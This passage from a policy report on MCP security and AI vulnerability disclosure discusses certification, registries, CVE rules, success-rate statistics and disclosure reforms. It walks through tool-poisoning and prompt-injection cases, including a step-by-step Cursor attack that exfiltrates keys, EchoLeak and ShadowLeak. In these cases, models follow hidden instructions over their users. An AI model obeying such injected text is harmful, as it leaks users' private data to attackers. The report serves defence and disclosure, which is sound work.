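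Free scanning would help small developers, but certifying a server as safe is much harder than issuing a website certificate. Let's Encrypt only has to check that the applicant controls a web address, while a scanner has to determine how code behaves. Existing scanners are often wrong. In Kraishan's manual check, 39 of 42 warnings about unpinned dependencies were correct, but only seven of 42 warnings about command injection were. Different scanners also flag different servers. When Ananto and colleagues compared ToFu with a code review by the language model Claude Sonnet 5, ToFu flagged 118 servers and Claude flagged 119, but only 71 servers were in both groups.

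A certificate would also go out of date quickly. Among servers whose registry entries changed between versions, the median time to the first change was less than a day. It would be more realistic to certify narrow facts that a program can recheck, such as whether a server rejects requests with an unfamiliar Host header or a token meant for another service.

A browser user is there to see a warning, but an agent may run overnight with no one watching, and Majeed and colleagues found that only 37.2% of host applications made the user approve tool calls. If most servers had no certificate at first, users would also see the warning constantly and learn to dismiss it. A specific message, such as "this server failed the test for a known flaw", would appear less often and give the user a better reason to stop. For an unattended agent, the host should block the connection and notify its operator.

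A mandate gives operators a deadline, but whoever imposes it needs power over them. The US government could give orders about its own websites. Companies and agencies can likewise refuse to buy or run an MCP server that fails a test. This would put pressure on commercial suppliers, but little on the individual developers who, according to Padilla, publish most MCP servers. A mandate also needs an agreed test, or suppliers will use whichever scanner gives the best result.

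### Who could enforce an upgrade

Registries could warn users about versions with known flaws, but MCP's official registry lacks some of the necessary information. It does not record the definitions of a server's tools, so clients cannot use it to detect changes to a tool. Kraishan found that 40.6% of the 8,900 servers with several versions had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. 370 servers had moved to a different host, which is more worrying for users because the protocol does not notify clients of such moves. Most of these moves were probably routine.

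Kraishan recommends that the registry record tool definitions, publish the differences between versions and make users consent again when a server moves. Clients could also remember the approved host and package, and alert the user if either changed. These checks would catch some malicious changes, but they could delay a security fix if every update needed approval. A registry could reduce the delay by marking releases that fix a known flaw, but this wouldn't help with private servers that aren't listed in it.

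SDK teams can make the safe choice the default. Kraishan suggests that new servers accept connections only from the same computer unless the developer chooses otherwise, and Padilla wants OAuth turned on by default for HTTP servers. These defaults, like an SDK's deprecation warnings, reach only developers who install the new version.

Hosting platforms can reach people who ignore their SDK. Padilla found 687 tools that appeared to run system commands on servers that did not require a login. He recommends that platforms such as Vercel, Hugging Face and Railway scan for such servers and warn the operator before a server becomes public. Scanning new deployments would also catch flawed servers that return at a new address.

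The companies behind the largest hosts have the most influence, because a server loses many of its users if ChatGPT or Claude blocks it. They could test a server when a user adds it, repeat the test regularly and stop connecting to it if a serious flaw remains after a deadline. Browser makers did something similar with early versions of TLS. The host company would need permission for any test beyond ordinary messages. When Ananto and colleagues ran ToFu on their own machine, one MCP server deleted files outside its workspace and another closed terminal sessions it did not own.

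This power would belong to a few companies, some of which compete with the developers they would be judging. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all make AI products and have seats on the Agentic AI Foundation's governing board. Bucknall and colleagues note that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the foundation's charter during its first three years, and they found no policy on conflicts of interest. A host's owner could exclude a rival's server on doubtful security grounds, or exempt its own.

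Large hosts should still refuse servers with serious, demonstrable flaws, since many operators may never fix them otherwise. But the hosts need rules that outsiders can check. They should publish the test they use, apply it to their own servers, and give developers notice before refusing a server, unless attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Developers also need somewhere to appeal. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, another part of the Linux Foundation, has an advisory board for organisations that use its software but do not sell it. The Agentic AI Foundation could create a similar board to hear disputes, with no seats for the companies that run the hosts.

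## Handling flaws that depend on a model's behaviour

An operator who repeats the Host header test on an unchanged server gets the same result every time. Attacks on agents are often less predictable, because many work only if a language model follows an attacker's instructions. A researcher may succeed on the third attempt and then fail ten times in a row. This affects who can repair the flaw, what a report must contain, and how to show that the repair worked.

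### How a tool's description becomes an attack

In tool poisoning, the operator of an MCP server hides instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), from a company that sells security tools for agents, demonstrated the attack on the code editor Cursor:

1. The user connected a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The description also told the model to read private files and pass their contents to the tool in an extra argument.
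2. Cursor gave the model the whole description but showed the user only a short summary.
3. The user asked for a sum. The model read the files and prepared a call that contained them.
4. Cursor asked the user to approve the call without showing the full argument.
5. The server received the files, which included the user's login keys.

Every message was valid MCP, and the attack would have failed at step 3 if the model had ignored the hidden instructions. In a second experiment, the malicious tool never ran. Its description contained an instruction to change the recipient whenever the model used a separate, trusted email tool, and the agent sent the user's emails to the attacker.

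A server can also offer a harmless tool and change it after the user approves it, which Invariant Labs calls a "rug pull". According to Model Context Protocol, a server's list of tools MAY change over time, and the server SHOULD notify clients that have asked to hear about changes. Clients have no matching duty to ask the user for approval again. Most changes are probably routine, so a client can't treat every new description as an attack.

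A malicious update may change a tool's code instead of its description. Bucknall and colleagues mention an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that built up trust over 15 versions and then began copying users' emails to an outside address. The attack did not need the model to follow malicious instructions, so a better model would not have stopped it.

Invariant Labs recommends pinning, in which the client stores a fingerprint of each approved tool description and checks it before using the tool. Pinning catches a changed description regardless of how the model behaves. It doesn't help if the first description was already malicious, or if a remote server changes its code but not the description.

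### Who owns the flaw

Bucknall and colleagues compare tool poisoning to phishing, which exploits a person's trust but still needs a protocol to deliver the message. Four parties could each do something about it:

| Party | What it controls | Why it cannot solve the problem alone |
|---|---|---|
| Specification's maintainers | Rules on approval, changed tools and labelling the source of text | No rule can make a model ignore what it reads |
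| Host's developer | What the model reads, what the user sees and which actions need approval | Software cannot reliably recognise every malicious instruction |
| Model's developer | How often the model follows injected instructions | The rate is rarely zero, and the host may use another company's model |
| Tool's author | The tool's description and code | A malicious author will not fix it, and an honest one cannot control the web pages a tool fetches |

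Under the full-compliance test, the Cursor case looks mainly like a fault in the host. In MCP, clients SHOULD show users a tool's inputs before a call, and a user who saw a private key in a request to add two numbers could have refused. The test is less conclusive when the last safeguard is a person's attention. The changed tool is easier to classify. It exposes a gap in the specification, because a host could follow every rule and still load the new description without asking anyone.

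In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) place more responsibility on the specification. One example is Sampling, a deprecated feature that lets a server request text from the client's model. A server could label its own text as the user's, and none of the three hosts they examined showed users the difference. Maloyan and Namiot accept that the hosts could have added a warning, but argue that the specification's omission made the attack possible. Across 847 attack scenarios, 52.8% of attacks succeeded through MCP, compared with 26.4% when the same tools were connected directly.

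These figures warrant some caution because Maloyan and Namiot describe the specification as "v1.0", a label MCP has never used, and tested models from 2024. Their comparison still suggests that a protocol's design can make a model's weakness more dangerous.

*Tool Metadata Poisoning*, a developer's article, quotes MCP's November 2025 revision: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." The protocol cannot control whether a model obeys a hidden instruction, but the specification could require clients to get fresh approval when a tool's description changes, and a conformance test could check that they do.

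The host's developer is usually the best person to contact first, because the host can limit the damage even when the model obeys. Maloyan and Namiot measured this for attacks that spread from one server to another:

| Rule for passing data between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| The user must approve | 31.7% | 87.4% |
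| Never allowed | 8.7% | 61.8% |

When the model was only instructed not to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation, 47.2% of the attacks still succeeded. Restrictions in the host's code were more effective, but the strictest one stopped the agent from finishing about a third of the work it could otherwise do. A host's developer could reasonably choose a moderate restriction and ask the model's developer to reduce the remaining risk.

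### EchoLeak

The best-known prompt injection flaw with a CVE ID is EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711, which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and company documents. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could put private data into its answer in a form that made the employee's software send the data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

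*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the disclosure. Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May and published the CVE record on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on them. The embargo lasted about five months, well beyond the usual 90 days, but it left no implementers uninformed because only Microsoft could change the service.

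The attack depended on the model following the email's instructions and on several ordinary safeguards failing. A classifier did not recognise the email as an injection attempt. A filter missed some links in Copilot's answer, the user's software loaded images automatically, and the list of permitted websites included a Microsoft service that could forward the request. Microsoft could therefore block the attack by fixing one of these safeguards, without first building a model that never follows injected text.

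GCVE (2025) reproduces the CVE record, which labels Copilot an "exclusively hosted service" and gives no version number. Scanners cannot use such a record, but customers can learn from it that their data was at risk. Microsoft continued the practice with a later Copilot flaw, telling users in *CVE 2026 42824* that it had already fixed the problem and had published the CVE for transparency.

OpenAI's policy is more restrictive. The company generally assigns CVE IDs for software it distributes but generally does not reserve them for flaws on its servers (OpenAI, 2025). The policy also excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and directs reports of these to separate safety channels. It doesn't mention instructions hidden in emails or web pages. A leak caused by such instructions may count as a security flaw, because the policy covers threats to the confidentiality of data, but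 a researcher could be unsure where to report it.

The server rule could leave out flaws like ShadowLeak. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a malicious email could make ChatGPT's research agent search a connected Gmail account and send private data to an attacker. The request that sent the data came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own network might not have seen it. Researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Under the policy OpenAI published that November, a similar flaw would normally get no CVE ID.

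OpenAI's approach avoids records that don't require anyone to act. Microsoft's seems better for customers who need to judge whether attackers might have taken data before the fix.

### What the CVE rules say about AI

Under the CVE Program's rules, a CNA must not use the type of technology, such as AI or cloud services, as its only reason for deciding whether to assign an ID. It can still decide that a particular behaviour has no security impact.

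Several other rules bear on model behaviour:

- **Imperfect detection.** Getting past a safeguard that can never be perfect SHOULD NOT count as a vulnerability by itself. Fooling Copilot's injection classifier would not have earned an ID, but using that failure to extract private data did.
- **Malicious products.** Deliberately malicious general-purpose code never counts as a vulnerability, so a server that someone built to poison agents probably gets no ID. A product that somebody later modified to make it malicious MAY get one, which could cover a case like Postmark's.
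- **Unsafe defaults.** CNAs SHOULD treat surprising, poorly documented default behaviour as a vulnerability. A host that accepts changed tool descriptions without telling the user might qualify.

At a Board meeting in October 2025, the CVE programme's AI working group presented a draft playbook on when flaws such as prompt injection should get CVE IDs. The group emphasised that most problems arise in the applications that use AI models rather than in the models themselves.

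NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends the view in its title by comparing models to databases. If an application lets a stranger run database queries, the fault is in the application, even though the database carries out the queries. NVIDIA would likewise assign the CVE ID to the application that gives a model too much access. It allows one possible exception, for a model whose training data an attacker has poisoned to create a hidden trigger.

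NVIDIA's argument works well for weaknesses that all language models share, because users would learn little from an ID for one model. It works less well if an update makes a model much easier to hijack. That problem would be specific to one product, and users could avoid it by going back to the earlier version, so a model-level ID could help them.

Even when a flaw has an ID, researchers may struggle to find it by category. The standard list of software weaknesses has an entry for prompts that fail to separate a user's input from a developer's instructions. CIRCL's copy of the entry, *Common Weakness Enumeration*, warns that an indirect injection or a jailbreak may have a different root cause. EchoLeak's record uses an older category for injection of any kind. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) built a system of AI agents to sort records from 2021 to 2025, separating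 attacks on models from other flaws in AI products.

### Where ordinary disclosure is enough

Many prompt injection flaws can still be fixed with an ordinary software update. For example, CVE-2024-3303 let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue in GitLab, a platform for software projects. The CVE record, reproduced by CIRCL, lists the exact ranges of affected versions, and customers could install a fixed version.

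Amazon's Strands Agents Tools had a similar flaw in 2026. One tool required a person's consent before running Python code. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes how a crafted prompt could bypass that consent by getting another tool to call it. Version 0.8.5 fixed the problem.

A report of a flaw that depends on a model's behaviour can follow the usual disclosure steps if the fix works whatever the model writes. One such fix is a consent check that no prompt can bypass. Engineers can test it by sending the dangerous request directly, without a model. If a fix only makes the model less likely to send that request, they need different evidence that it works.

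### Reporting results that vary

Suppose a researcher runs a tool poisoning attack 20 times against one host and succeeds three times. The observed rate is 15%, but 20 trials are too few to establish the true rate. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a range of plausible values. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of trials and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

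[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.15 and n = 20, this becomes (0.246 ± 0.184) ÷ 1.192, so the attack's true success rate might be anywhere from about 5% to 36%.

An engineer who receives the report may try the attack a few times without success. If the true success rate is 15%, five attempts will all fail about 44% of the time (0.85⁵), so it would be a mistake to close the report after five failures. The CVE Program's trial for AI companies that find flaws requires "reproducible evidence". For an attack that works only sometimes, that evidence should be a success rate that somebody else can check.

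The developer then changes the host, and the attack fails in 20 new trials. This is weak evidence that the change worked. If the change had no effect and the attack was going to succeed in three of the 40 trials, all three successes would fall in the first 20 about 12% of the time (20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38).

If n trials produce no successes, the highest plausible success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no successes in n trials would be below 5%.

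| Trials with no success | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even a 1% success rate may be too high, because attackers can repeat their attempts. If each attempt is independent, someone who sends 300 malicious emails has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. For a tool that can make payments, the host should block the action in code instead of relying on a low success rate.

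The rate also depends on the set-up. When Maloyan and Namiot put one malicious server alone with an agent, attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time, but the figure rose to 78.3% when the agent had five servers. A useful report therefore needs more than a count:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and test dates | A developer may update a hosted model without changing the name that users see |
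| Model settings and the host's instructions | Settings such as temperature, which controls randomness, can change the result |
| Host version, protocol revision and connected servers | They determine what the model reads and what it can do |
| Approval settings | The same model output may be harmless if a person has to approve the action |
| Number of trials, number of successes and the definition of success | A model that asks to read a file has done less harm than one that has sent it |
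| How the researcher chose the attack text | The best of 50 wordings may have looked good by luck |

The researcher should choose the number of trials in advance and start each one in a new conversation. Stopping at the first success would exaggerate the success rate. If the researcher tried many wordings to find one that worked, the reported rate should come from fresh trials of that wording.

Repeating the original attack text after a fix shows only that this text no longer works. *Agentic AI Security*, a survey of attacks and defences (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), cites research in which attackers adapted their text to each of eight defences against indirect injection and succeeded 50% of the time. Tests after a fix should therefore include new wordings written by someone who knows how the defence works. Running three hundred trials is practical for a short tool call but may not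 be for an agent that works for hours on each task.

### When a model update changes the answer

Bucknall and colleagues point out that people's susceptibility to scams changes little over time, while developers often replace the models inside agents. An attack can therefore start or stop working within months even if nobody has changed the protocol, the host or the tool.

Maloyan and Namiot's results suggest how large the change could be. Attacks through Sampling succeeded 58.3% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 71.4% against GPT-4o and 72.1% against Llama 3.1 70B. A host that switched from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o would have become easier to attack, even if nothing else changed. All three models are old, so these results are weak evidence about current products.

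An advisory that credits a new model with fixing a flaw should give the model's version and the date of the tests. The host's developer should keep those tests and rerun them before adopting another model. If the attack works again, people who relied on the advisory need a new notice. The CVE rules allow for this, since CNAs MAY treat the effects of technical or social change over time as a new vulnerability. One example in the rules is encryption that became unsafe as computers grew faster.

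A model's developer can also protect many hosts at once by updating the model. If an update halves an attack's success rate, every product that adopts it benefits, including those whose developers never heard about the flaw. Products that stay on the old version remain exposed.

### Proposed changes to disclosure

Researchers and companies have suggested several ways to adapt disclosure to AI. Parts of most of them already exist:

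| Change | Already in use | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared flaw reports | Separate channels for security and safety | One form for both, and a centre that passes reports to everyone affected |
| Protection for testers | A US policy for prosecutors that covers good-faith security research | A standard promise from AI companies that also covers safety testing |
| Scores that count autonomy | CVSS and some labels that describe how an attack works | Scores that add an agent's autonomy and permissions |
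| Joint notice | CVE rules on notifying suppliers | A standing arrangement between model developers and protocol maintainers |
| Emergency disabling | Switches in services that one company hosts | A way to withdraw trust from a server across many hosts |

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard report for AI flaws of every kind, from security holes to harmful or biased output. It also calls for a coordination centre, because a flaw in one company's model often affects other companies' models. A common form would help with tool poisoning, which is both a security problem for the user and a sign that the model follows the wrong instructions.

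A single queue for all reports would be harder to run than separate ones, because a leaked password may need a fix within hours, while a complaint about biased answers may need months of study by different people. Secrecy also suits the password leak better, since the public may need to hear about bias before a company has a solution. A sensible compromise is to collect all reports through one form and send them to separate teams.

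Existing organisations could host some of this work. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* supports a US centre for sharing information about AI threats and calls for the CVE Program to adopt standards for AI vulnerabilities. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has become a CNA, but according to TechInformed, its initial scope covers only its own software tools.

**Protection for testers.** A researcher who runs 300 injection attempts against a hosted agent looks much like an attacker. The company hosting the agent might suspend the researcher's account before the test is complete, or threaten to sue. Longpre and colleagues therefore want AI companies to promise not to punish good-faith testing that follows published rules.

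Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. This policy does not prevent lawsuits or account suspensions, and it may not cover testing for bias or dangerous advice. Companies reasonably worry that criminals would also claim to be researchers, but they can limit this risk by protecting only people who use their own accounts and test data, stop if they reach anyone else's information, and report what they find. The case for this protection is strong because researchers need repeated trials to make a report convincing, and those trials are the most likely to get them banned.

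**Scores that count autonomy.** Severity scores are already uncertain. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 under CVSS 3.1, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both agreed that the attacker needed no account and no action by the user. Under the CVSS formula, deciding that the attack crosses a security boundary would raise the 7.5 to 8.6, and also counting a small loss of integrity would raise it to 9.3.

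OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, has drafted a scoring system for vulnerabilities in AI agents. An early version from 2025 rated ten traits, such as autonomy, tool use and memory, for a total out of 10, then averaged that total with the CVSS score and adjusted the result for the level of threat. Rating these traits helps distinguish an assistant that suggests a payment from an agent that makes one.

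However, the average can understate a flaw's severity. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 in a simple agent rated 2 would drop to 5.9 before the adjustment, although an attacker could do just as much damage. The average could also count an agent's permissions and autonomy twice. CVSS already reflects both, because an agent with more permissions can cause more harm and an agent that acts alone needs no action from the user. Listing the agent's permissions beside the CVSS score would be simpler.

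CISA's labels in CVE records are another option. CISA rated the technical impact of both EchoLeak and the GitLab flaw as total, but labelled only EchoLeak as an attack that could be automated. These labels help a security team decide what to fix first without implying that an agent's autonomy can be measured to one decimal place.

**Joint notice.** A researcher who reports tool poisoning only to the host's developer may leave the model's developer unaware of a weakness that affects many other hosts. Under the CVE rules, a supplier that is a CNA and depends on a vulnerable component must notify the component's supplier, if that supplier is also a CNA. A hosted model could count as such a component, but the rule does not mention models or cover protocol maintainers who aren't CNAs.

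If the researcher notifies everyone at once, the host's developer can restrict the dangerous action while the model's developer tests other versions and the protocol's maintainers look for a missing rule. The host's developer can add an approval step in a day, but retraining a model takes far longer and may not succeed, so the publication date should depend on the host's fix. The researcher can give the model's developer the full attack text and tell the maintainers only which rule seems to be missing, unless they need more.

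In an emergency, a company can quickly switch off a feature in a service it hosts, as Twitter did with OAuth in 2009. Reddy and Gujral note that Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some situations. Excluding these messages loses some useful answers but keeps the attacker's text away from the model while engineers work on a better fix.

Nobody has a comparable switch for all of MCP, and even the protocol's expedited removal process takes months. Maloyan and Namiot propose a partial substitute. Companies such as Anthropic and Cursor would issue certificates to servers and could revoke one within four hours in an emergency. Hosts would refresh the list of revoked certificates every hour. The wider proposal also signs messages and restricts data flow between servers. In tests, it reduced the success rate of ordinary indirect injection from 47.8%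 to 18.4%. A certificate identifies a server but can't show whether a web page the server fetches contains malicious instructions.

Such a system would also let a false report or a biased certificate issuer cut off an honest server. Any emergency block should therefore expire after a short time unless someone reviews the evidence and renews it. Hosts can avoid part of the problem by offering switches that restrict an agent without shutting it down. During an incident, an administrator could stop an agent from using web pages and private files in the same task but still let it use either one alone. A company that depends on its agents is more likely to use this kind of switch than a full shutdown.
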